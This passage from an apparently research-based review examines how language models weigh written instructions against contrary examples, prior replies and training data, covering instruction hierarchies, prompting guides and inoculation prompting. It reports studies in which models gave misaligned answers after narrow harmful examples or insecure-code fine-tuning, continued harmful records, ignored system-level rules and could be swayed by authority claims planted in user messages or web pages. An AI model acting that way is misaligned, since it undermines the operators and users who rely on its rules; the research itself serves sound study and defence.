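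The other rows show how much the rest of the prompt mattered. A randomly chosen example helped the largest model considerably, but the fixed example did not help until the researchers added an explanation of its answer. With the explanation, the 8-billion model did better than the 540-billion one. Part of the gain from the explanation might come from a change in scoring, because the researchers checked a written answer in the last row and compared probabilities in the others. The solved examples in these prompts agreed with the instruction, so they may have helped by clarifying the word "unexpectedly", which McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge is vague.

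In the most recent published retest, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave nine of the prize tasks to Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, varying the amount of reasoning instead of model size. Claude Sonnet 4 got better at breaking the pattern as it reasoned longer, and accuracy rose or stayed about the same on most of the prize tasks. The near-zero scores come from models built in 2022 or earlier, so they are no reason to think current models can't do the task.

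Another prize task sets an instruction against a prior, much as Farajidizaji and Raina did, but the trend with model size was the opposite. For example, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. PaLM's accuracy fell from 71.5% at 1 billion parameters to 44.1% at 540 billion. PaLM had no post-training, which may be why size strengthened its priors more than its tendency to follow the instruction.

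### Benchmark scores and sibling models

Camassa and Shiller checked whether more capable models followed instructions more often despite contrary replies. They compared the average instruction-following rates of their 13 models with scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and IFBench, a test of instruction-following. None of the correlations was statistically significant. With fixed phrases, every p-value was above 0.28. With full responses, the correlation was 0.35 for GPQA (p = 0.24) and 0.55 for IFBench (p = 0.052).

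The IFBench result is close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but 13 models are too few for a firm conclusion. A 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.55 would run from roughly 0 to 0.85. Ordinary instruction-following could therefore be fairly strongly related to resistance to contrary replies, at least when the replies are full responses.

The two benchmarks provide little evidence about model size. Neither measures it, and the companies behind Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini have not published the sizes of those models. Models from different families also differ in their training data, post-training and chat format. Llama 3.3 70B and Hermes 4 70B have the same number of parameters, but they averaged 99% and 2%, respectively, on fixed phrases.

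Two pairs of models in the same data come closer to isolating the effect of size. From Gemma 3 12B to Gemma 3 27B, the average fell from 26% to 8% on fixed phrases but rose from 32% to 38% on full responses. From Qwen3 30B to Qwen3 235B, it fell from 4% to 1% on fixed phrases and from 42% to 32% on full responses. The confidence intervals overlap in every comparison except Gemma's on fixed phrases, where the difference favors the demonstrations, as one would expect if copying strengthens with size.

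The Qwen3 pair illustrates why the claims need separating. The larger model was clearly better at following unusual instructions in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but it was no better, and perhaps worse, at following an instruction that its earlier replies contradicted.

Other comparisons within model families tend to show the same pattern. In Wang and colleagues' mathematical tests, the more capable variants tended to follow the examples more often. In *History Anchors*, the larger siblings were more easily led to continue a harmful record, though an instruction had told them to be consistent with it. By contrast, *Persistent Personas* (2025) found that larger models drifted less from an assigned persona over long dialogues, although even the largest drifted somewhat. But the models mostly drifted back toward their usual manner, so the study shows larger models holding an instruction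 for longer against their priors, not against a history of contrary replies.

### Fewer errors, but the same response to them

Sinha and colleagues, whose running-total task showed that past errors lead to more errors, also tested whether size protects a model. It does help in one respect. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of no mistakes is

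H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This gives about 69 steps when p is 99% and 138 when p is 99.5%, so a small gain in accuracy can double the length of a task that the model can finish. Larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models lasted for more turns than smaller ones, even though nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. However, the formula overestimates this length, because accuracy fell as the task went on. Even Qwen3-32B, which lasted longest, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

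Larger size did not help once errors were in the history. When the planted history contained no errors, three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the researchers planted more errors. The paper's text concludes that larger size does not reduce this effect, while a figure caption states that it increases the effect. The caption's claim may partly reflect the larger models' higher starting accuracy, which left them further to fall. Larger models therefore benefit mainly from making fewer mistakes that they could later imitate.

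Sinha and colleagues also looked for this problem in more realistic work, using another team's annotated records of failed agent runs. They estimate that 48% of the failures on household chores resembled it, as did 33% in online shopping and 20% on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. They relied on descriptions of the failures and did not edit the histories and rerun the agents, so the figures do not establish what caused the failures.

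### Training stages

The clearest evidence on post-training comes from three versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, which share the same pretrained weights. The first had only supervised fine-tuning. The second added direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more probable. The third added reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Camassa and Shiller ran all three through their experiment:

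| Version | Fixed phrases, average | Fixed phrases, after one contrary reply | Full responses, average | Full responses, after one contrary reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4% | 43% | 4% | 30% |
| With preference training | 11% | 85% | 22% | 94% |
| With reinforcement learning as well | 11% | 85% | 22% | 94% |

Preference training made a large difference, and the reinforcement learning that followed added nothing to it. Because of this order, the comparison does not show what reinforcement learning would have done on its own, and different rewards might have had a different effect.

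Most of the gain came at the start of the conversation. After preference training, the model nearly always followed the instruction when one reply contradicted it, but the crossover count with full responses was still only 3. With fixed phrases, all three versions had stopped following the instruction by 16 replies. This looks more like a rise in L than a fall in w. Since the experiment lacks a baseline, the first version may have been bad at following these instructions even without contradicting replies. In that case, preference training improved instruction-following in general and did little to reduce the influence of the model's earlier replies.

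Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 provide a second comparison, with model size held constant at 70 billion parameters. The newer model did better with both fixed phrases and full responses, and here the gain came late in the conversation. With full responses, both models followed the instruction every time after one contrary reply, but the crossover count was 16 for Llama 3.1 and 22 for Llama 3.3. After 50 contrary replies with fixed phrases, Llama 3.1 followed the instruction 49% of the time and Llama 3.3 followed it 95% of the time. Camassa and Shiller attribute the gain to more extensive instruction tuning, which is plausible, but the two models may also differ in other ways.

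More training to follow instructions does not always help. Instruction tuning made Flan-PaLM rely more on the usual meanings of label words, and one of the prize tasks gave a similar result. The prompt in that task contains an instruction to repeat sentences exactly, examples of this being done, and then a sentence with a mistake. Larger models corrected the mistake more often, and the trend was stronger in two families trained to behave as assistants. Perhaps that training had also taught them to produce the well-written text that users want.

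### Turning reasoning on

Reasoning had a larger effect than any difference between training stages. Camassa and Shiller ran two of their models with reasoning on and off, scoring only the final reply:

| Model | Fixed phrases, off | Fixed phrases, on | Full responses, off | Full responses, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 64% | 57% | 92% |
| Hermes 4 70B | 2% | 68% | 4% | 60% |

The GPT-5.2 figures for fixed phrases are uncertain. The paper's main results give 10% with reasoning off, and its temperature comparison gives 53% with reasoning on. The gain is at least 36 points whichever figures are right. For Hermes, the crossover count rose from 1 to 31 with fixed phrases and from 1 to 22 with full responses, so it still followed the demonstrations eventually.

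Reasoning failed differently in each of the three Hermes traces that Camassa and Shiller published. One ends in a French translation, and in another the model settles on "USA" but outputs "EU". In the third, the user has asked for "I hate being helpful", but the eight hard-coded replies all read "I love being helpful". The model correctly identifies the request but guesses that the assistant "is programmed to respond positively", and then repeats the earlier phrase. It mistakes replies it didn't write for a limit on what it can say. Better judgment would have helped there and in the French case, but not in the "USA" case, where the model had already reached the right conclusion. Three selected traces can't show how common each failure is.

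Reasoning might also help regardless of its content, because it puts a long stretch of varied text between the last "EU" and the new reply, which could weaken copying. Replacing the reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length would test this.

Sinha and colleagues found an even stronger effect in Qwen3 models with reasoning on, which were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Other models prompted to work step by step still became less accurate as past errors increased. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the reasoning models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns may help the models start afresh. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers, which fits both explanations.

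Telling a model to check its earlier work helped less. Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of room in the prompt, because checking took so much text. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. The amount of computation alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. Gemma 3 12B gained only slightly when it produced several direct answers and took the most common one, using about as much text as step-by-step work would have needed.

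On unusual instructions, reasoning mattered more than size. These are the overall scores that Zhang and colleagues report for Qwen3, in percent:

| Model | English, without reasoning | English, with reasoning | Chinese, without reasoning | Chinese, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 30.4 | 49.2 | 31.4 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40.3 | 54.2 | 43.3 | 70.6 |

The smaller model with reasoning beat the larger one without it in both languages, although the two versions may also differ in training. Scores were lower with reasoning in one category, where the model was supposed to point out that a multiple-choice question had no correct option. On the English questions in this category, the 235-billion-parameter model scored 34.8% without reasoning and 5.9% with it.

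Longer reasoning can also give irrelevant material more influence. Gema and colleagues asked models to count two fruits, an apple and an orange, in prompts that also contained unrelated probability statements. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. That drop appeared only when the model chose how long to reason, so it may have reasoned for longer because it was already having difficulty with the question.

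In another of their tasks, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With no examples, longer reasoning led several models to rely on plausible but misleading facts, such as how much a student slept. A few solved examples largely corrected this. The examples gave the models actual data to reason from and did not contradict the instruction.

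## Specifying behavior by system prompt or by example data

A developer can specify an assistant's behavior by stating a rule in the system prompt, adding examples to the prompt, or training the model on examples. Many applications combine these methods, so the developer has to decide where to put the rule, what to do about examples that might undermine it, and how far a finding about one method applies to the others.

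### Whether the system prompt protects a rule

OpenAI states in its general prompting guide that its models prioritize developer messages over user messages. It compares the developer message to a function definition and the user message to the function's arguments. On this view, a model should follow a rule in the developer message even when a user's request, or presumably an example, contradicts it.

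Two studies from 2025 found that models often broke this ranking. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on pairs of formatting demands that no reply can satisfy together. For example, the system message asks for at least ten sentences, while the user asks for a blog post of fewer than five. The experiment combined 100 writing tasks with six such pairs, placing each demand in the system message in turn. When given only one demand, the models satisfied it 75% to 91% of the time. When given both, they satisfied the system message's demand in only 10% to 46% of responses on average, depending on the model.

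*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on nine tasks, including translation, password protection and tool use. It ranks system messages highest, followed by user messages, conversation history and tool results. GPT-4o scored 91.9% when one message contained all the instructions and 70.0% when a lower-ranked source contradicted a higher one. Qwen-2 72B, the open model that handled conflicts best, fell from 87.6% to 47.8%, and Llama 3.1 70B fell from 92.3% to 14.0%. The scoring penalizes replies that ask which instruction to follow, although OpenAI's *Model Spec* recommends asking in some such cases. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies.

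Neither study separates the effect of the system role from that of a message's position, and in Geng and colleagues' prompts the user's demand is also next to the task. In October 2026, Laddha and colleagues published an experiment that separates these features. They wrote 1,080 short scenarios with up to five incompatible instructions each, such as five ways to capitalize a field name. The instructions could come from the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result or a note saved from an earlier session. They collected nearly 1.9 million replies from fourteen open models, running most of them with reasoning both on and off.

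The table gives the range across models and reasoning settings, as a percentage of replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions:

| Model family | First of two lines in one message wins | Later of two separate messages wins | Policy in the system message beats a later line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 72–90 | 69–89 | 6–17 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 80–95 | 60–81 | 12–42 |
| gpt-oss | 75–76 | 51–58 | 63–76 |

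When the conflicting lines were in a single message, the models usually followed the earlier one. Across messages, the Qwen models mostly followed the later one, so they usually didn't follow a policy at the top of the conversation. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank system, developer and user messages in that order, followed the policy more often than not. That training is a plausible reason for the difference, although the two families also differ in chat format. If replies that took no action count as failures, the rate of following the policy falls from 76% to 51% for the larger gpt-oss model and from 63% to 35% for the smaller one.

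Laddha and colleagues also sent the same policy as labelled text in a user message, still in first place. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, every model followed the policy more often in the user message than in the real system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The system role itself may not be the cause, because the chat formats also place descriptions of the available tools in the system or developer message. In formatting tasks, which involved no tools, the policy no longer did worse in the real system message, and for gpt-oss the real role raised its success by 11 to 14 points.

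These experiments set instructions against other instructions, not against examples. A model might follow a system-prompt rule more often when examples contradict it than when another instruction does, because examples don't contain commands. It might also follow the rule less often, because examples can accumulate over a long conversation while an opposing instruction usually appears once.

The trading simulations by Menon and colleagues come closer, because the goal was in the system prompt and the contrary behavior was in the action history. Some models returned to the goal and others kept drifting, so putting the goal in the system prompt did not always keep models to it. Camassa and Shiller put their instruction in a user message. Nobody appears to have tested the same rule in both the system prompt and a user message against the same contrary replies.

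### What the developers' documentation recommends

OpenAI's clearest warnings are in guides to older models. *Reasoning best practices*, written for models such as o3 and o4-mini, recommends trying a prompt without examples first. If examples are needed, they should "align very closely" with the instructions, because discrepancies may give poor results. *Using GPT-4.1* advises developers to check for conflicting or wrong instructions and examples when a prompt doesn't work as expected, and to include any important behavior from the examples in the written rules. According to this guide, GPT-4.1 tends to follow the instruction nearer the end of the prompt when two instructions conflict, but the guide does not make the same claim about conflicts between an instruction and an example.

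OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* has no advice about contradictory examples, but it describes a change that could affect such conflicts. Starting with GPT-6.2, one of OpenAI's programming interfaces places "top-level instructions" after the rest of the input. The guide recommends moving reusable instructions to a developer message at the beginning, where the system can store and reuse the processed text at lower cost. The cheapest position for a standing rule may therefore not be where the model follows it most reliably. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss followed a developer message that came last about 88% of the time, but OpenAI gives no comparable figures for GPT-6.2.

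Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends examples that are relevant and diverse enough that Claude does not pick up unintended patterns. It also recommends wrapping examples in tags to distinguish them from instructions. An earlier Anthropic guide, for the Claude 4 models, advises developers to make sure that examples "align with the behaviors you want to encourage". Neither guide's advice on examples covers whether examples or instructions should prevail when they conflict.

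Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* tells developers to always accompany examples with clear instructions, because a model may otherwise pick up on accidental relationships among the examples. It also warns that too many examples can make a model "overfit", or follow the details of the examples too closely.

All three companies treat a mismatch as a mistake to correct before using the prompt. Their guidance does not include figures on how often models follow the rule when the mismatch remains. OpenAI's system of ranked messages does not provide an answer either, because its general guide recommends putting examples in the developer message alongside the rules, which gives both the same author and the same authority.

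Developers can also supply a contrary demonstration by accident, for example by asking for plain prose in a heavily formatted prompt. According to Anthropic's current guide, a prompt's formatting may influence the reply, so removing Markdown (a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists) from the prompt can reduce its use in the output. According to the same guide, Claude models from version 4.6 on no longer accept a partly written final reply, but developers can still insert hard-coded assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation, with the risks that Camassa and Shiller found.

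### Correcting, varying or leaving out examples

In Liang and colleagues' coding tasks, examples with wrong outputs greatly lowered a capable model's success rate, which is good evidence that examples should at least be correct. Correcting the examples removes their conflict with the instructions, so the result does not depend on which the model would follow.

If the rule is already precise, the developer may not need examples. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 edit presentations with or without a demonstration (a record of how to carry out the task). They used 43 vague requests, such as making a slide look more professional, and 42 precise ones. The agent completed 76.7% of the vague tasks without a demonstration and 86.0% with a numbered list of actions, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the list grouped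 the same actions under named steps, such as "Apply bold formatting", the rate was 90.7%. Six tasks that had failed without a demonstration succeeded with the grouped list, and no task that had succeeded without one failed.

For the precise requests, the rate stayed between 85.7% and 88.1% with every kind of demonstration and with none. This suggests that examples are most useful when the author cannot easily put the desired result into words. However, the vague and precise requests were for different tasks, which may have differed in other ways. A stronger test would describe each task both vaguely and precisely.

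Varying the examples is also sensible, because if every sample reply begins with the same greeting or has the same label, the model cannot tell from the examples whether that feature is part of the task. In Liu's experiment, accuracy on one class collapsed when all eight examples had the other class's label. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 guide reports a milder problem, in which models repeat sample phrases word for word, and recommends telling the model to vary them.

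Camassa and Shiller's results are consistent with this, because most models abandoned an instruction sooner when the replies contradicting it repeated a fixed phrase than when those replies varied. But they varied only the replies that contradicted the instruction. To test the usual advice directly, researchers would have to keep a written rule constant and compare uniform with varied examples that follow it.

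### When more examples make results worse

Large numbers of examples can cause problems even when the examples are correct and agree with the instruction. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to classify software requirements. A functional requirement describes what a program does, while a non-functional one concerns qualities such as speed or security. The prompts defined the task, named the classes and contained between 0 and 160 examples.

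On the larger of the two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B did best with about 5 to 20 examples and gradually got worse with more. DeepSeek-V3 leveled off, and Mistral 7B kept improving. Llama 3.2 3B declined from the start, and with more than 20 examples it either classified everything as functional or gave answers that seemed random.

Longer prompts and less relevant examples could both have contributed to the decline. In the comparison that shows it most clearly, Tang and colleagues chose the examples whose wording was closest to the new requirement, so a set of 160 included many that were less relevant than those in a set of five. The study also covers only one narrow kind of classification, with models that are now old. O'Brien and colleagues found cases in which hundreds of examples were useful.

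This result gives prompt writers a reason to test different numbers of examples instead of including every available one. It does not show that extra examples weaken a contrary instruction, because the examples and the instruction agreed here.

### Stating what should decide

Sometimes a developer cannot correct the examples, perhaps because they are earlier replies, logged actions or files that belong to someone else. The developer can still add information to the prompt that makes the right choice easier for the model. In the strongest such result, Tian and colleagues' status labels removed most of the effect of a misleading precedent.

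Another option is to remove old replies, which often helped in the experiments on conversations but can delete facts that an agent needs. According to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 guide, editing earlier parts of a conversation may also cause the interface to discard the model's saved reasoning. The model may then give worse answers or use more tokens to repeat its work. Evidence from older models, which had no saved reasoning to lose, may overstate the benefit of removing replies.

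The wording of the rule also matters. In Wang and colleagues' mathematical conflicts, models followed the rule over contrary examples more often when it was written in formal notation than in plain language. Formal notation is useful for a formula or a threshold but hard to apply to a rule about tone.

A developer can also state which source has priority. Geng and colleagues tested a simple version by adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message. The table gives the percentage of all responses that satisfied only the system message's demand, for short prompts and for longer ones with more realistic detail:

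| Model | Short prompt | Short prompt with emphasis | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt with emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 63.8 | 35.8 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7 | 49.4 | 41.8 | 43.6 |
| Claude | 20.3 | 32.6 | 41.0 | 47.5 |
| Llama 70B | 14.2 | 31.7 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| Llama 8B | 6.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen | 10.1 | 11.8 | 8.9 | 8.7 |

Geng and colleagues' sentence helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but the average gain was only about 7 points. In Xu and Wu's experiment, one sentence almost completely reversed the behavior of two coding agents. Their sentence named both sources and specified which should take priority, whereas Geng and colleagues' sentence only stressed one demand without mentioning the other. That difference could explain part of the gap, but Xu and Wu also tested much newer agents on different tasks.

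Numbered priorities work fairly well in recent models. Laddha and colleagues numbered each instruction and told the models that lower numbers took priority. Among replies that followed one of the instructions, Qwen3.5-122B obeyed the numbering 95% of the time with reasoning on and 76% with reasoning off. But when usable replies that followed neither instruction were also counted, no model reached 95%, even with only two priority levels. Counting those replies lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score, for example, from 98.5% to 87.1%.

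Geng and colleagues also found that models followed instructions more reliably when the prompt attributed them to an authority, an expert or a consensus than when it relied on the system role. A developer could use such wording to strengthen a rule, but the finding also points to a risk, because user messages and web pages can contain the same claims of authority.

All these tests of stated priority except Xu and Wu's involved conflicting instructions. The closest evidence on the assistant's earlier replies comes from Camassa and Shiller, who told the model that the replies were hard-coded, but this only partly fixed the problem. Nobody seems to have tried the more direct sentence, "If my instructions and your earlier replies disagree, follow my instructions."

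Developers can't count on the model to report a conflict either. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, at most 3% of the replies that chose between two instructions mentioned a conflict or hedged. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in nearly every run on Xu and Wu's projects, so newer agents may report conflicts more often. It is safer to check the prompt for conflicts before using it.

### Narrow examples with broad effects

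Examples can also influence behavior that they don't show. Afonin and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) gave models a few examples of harmful answers on one narrow subject and then asked unrelated, harmless questions. Some of the models' answers to these questions were misaligned. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and first found it in models trained on narrow harmful data.

Telling the models to put safety first reduced the misaligned answers, while telling them to put consistency with the context first increased them. Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between following the context and the models' safety training. On that explanation, the examples work against the safety training, and the added instruction strengthens one or the other. This agrees with *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, in which harmful text had much more influence when the prompt asked the model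 to continue in the text's style.

The effect depends on the examples. In a related effect, a model trained on harmless facts about a historical figure adopts that person's outlook on other subjects. The forum post *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that examples in a prompt can produce a similar shift. However, the method failed with three datasets from the original training study, those on German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names.

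Given these results, the usual advice to check that each example agrees with the rule may not be enough. Examples about investment might break no rule about medical questions and still affect how the assistant answers them. A developer who uses unusual examples therefore has reason to test the assistant on other subjects too.

### Training on cases or on reasons

With training, a developer can change the assistant's behavior without including a rule or examples in every prompt. The obvious method is to collect situations like those that cause trouble and train the model on good responses to them.

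*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), an Anthropic study, found a limit to this method. It tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which they could misbehave. Training on cases close to the test raised the test score, but independent audits found no matching improvement. The models had apparently learned to handle that kind of case without becoming better behaved in general.

Less direct training worked better. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its own misbehavior on the test. Because a human faced the dilemma in those conversations, the model could not have succeeded just by repeating a memorized response. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which explains how Claude should behave and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

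The documents state principles, but the stories and the advice conversations are demonstrations. These demonstrations differ from the test-like cases in subject, format and probably in how much reasoning they contain. The findings are therefore better evidence about which training material generalizes than about whether written rules are stronger than examples. They also don't show that the same documents would help in a system prompt.

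### An instruction can change what training examples teach

An instruction that accompanies training examples can change their effect on the model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, and the models then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. When the training data included a harmless reason for the flaws, such as a lesson on computer security, the broad misalignment did not appear. The reason changes the kind of assistant the code suggests, from one that harms its users to one that does as they ask.

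Inoculation prompting deliberately uses this effect. When training data contains an unwanted trait, the developer instructs the model in the training prompts to show that trait, then leaves the instruction out after training. The trained model shows less of the trait than if the training prompts had been neutral.

Two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* introduced the method in October 2025. The one subtitled "Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment" reports a small experiment with harmless traits. The researchers divided 3,372 requests between training and testing, and trained a model to give playful, brief replies. With neutral training prompts, the model learned both traits. When the training prompts asked for brevity, later tests with neutral prompts showed that the model had become almost as playful but hardly any briefer.

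The reason seems to be that training changes a model only as far as its behavior falls short of the examples. Let T* be the strength of the trait in the training examples and Tₛ its strength in the model's replies before training, when the prompt includes instruction s. Training then has to change the trait by about T* − Tₛ. If a fraction k of that change carries over to prompts without the instruction, the lasting effect is roughly

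k × (T* − Tₛ)

Suppose the examples score 8 for brevity on a ten-point scale, and k is 0.6. If the model scores 3 on the plain requests before training, training adds 5 points, and the model keeps all of them when the prompt stays the same. If an instruction to be brief already raises its score to 7.5, training adds only 0.5 points, of which 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) carries over to neutral prompts. These numbers are illustrative, but the researchers estimated a factor like k from their results.

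The formula also predicts that developers could make the instruction too strong. If the instruction brings the brevity score to 9, the model is briefer than the examples, and training reduces its brevity by a point. The model could then be wordier than before on neutral prompts. The researchers observed such a case and call it "overinoculation".

The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), gives a similar explanation. It reports that an inoculating instruction works only if its meaning fits the trait. An arbitrary sentence doesn't have the same effect, so the instruction does more than mark the training prompts as different. The trained models may learn to show the trait only when something in the prompt calls for it.

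The protection is incomplete, since models inoculated against emergent misalignment still gave misaligned answers, though very rarely, and the trait may appear more in some contexts than in others. The paper's experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show whether the method works with reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own attempts and an instruction to misbehave could lead it to find new ways to misbehave.

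### Why findings about prompts may not apply to training

Inoculation shows that the effects of prompting can be a misleading guide to the effects of training. Although an instruction and examples that agree in a prompt usually make the behavior more likely, adding an instruction that agrees with the examples during training can make the behavior less likely once the instruction is removed.

Examples in a prompt stop influencing the model when the developer removes them, while the effect of training can persist in conversations where neither the examples nor the original instruction appears. Supervised fine-tuning also makes each training reply more probable, whether or not that reply obeyed the instruction before it.

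Suppose a training set repeatedly pairs a request for Russian with replies in French. The model might learn to reply in French more often, to treat "Russian" as meaning "French", or to disregard standing instructions in general. Camassa and Shiller's experiment shows how often a model follows such replies instead of the instruction within one conversation. It can't show which of these behaviors the model would learn from them in training.

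Training can also change how a model uses examples. Arbitrary labels in a prompt teach a model one mapping for one task. When Wei, Hou and colleagues trained models on examples with arbitrary labels, a method called symbol tuning, the models learned to rely more on the examples in later prompts.

Emergent misalignment suggests that training a model on examples and putting examples in its prompt have overlapping but not equivalent effects. Researchers first produced it by training on narrow data, and they could not reproduce it with examples in a prompt. Afonin and colleagues later did, using other models and examples. If examples in a prompt don't shift a model's behavior, that is therefore weak evidence that training on them would be harmless.

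A developer who trains on example data should test the trained model on prompts with and without any instruction that accompanied the training data, and on requests about unrelated subjects. Testing only on cases like the training examples would miss both the leakage seen with inoculation and the lack of general improvement that Kutasov and colleagues found.
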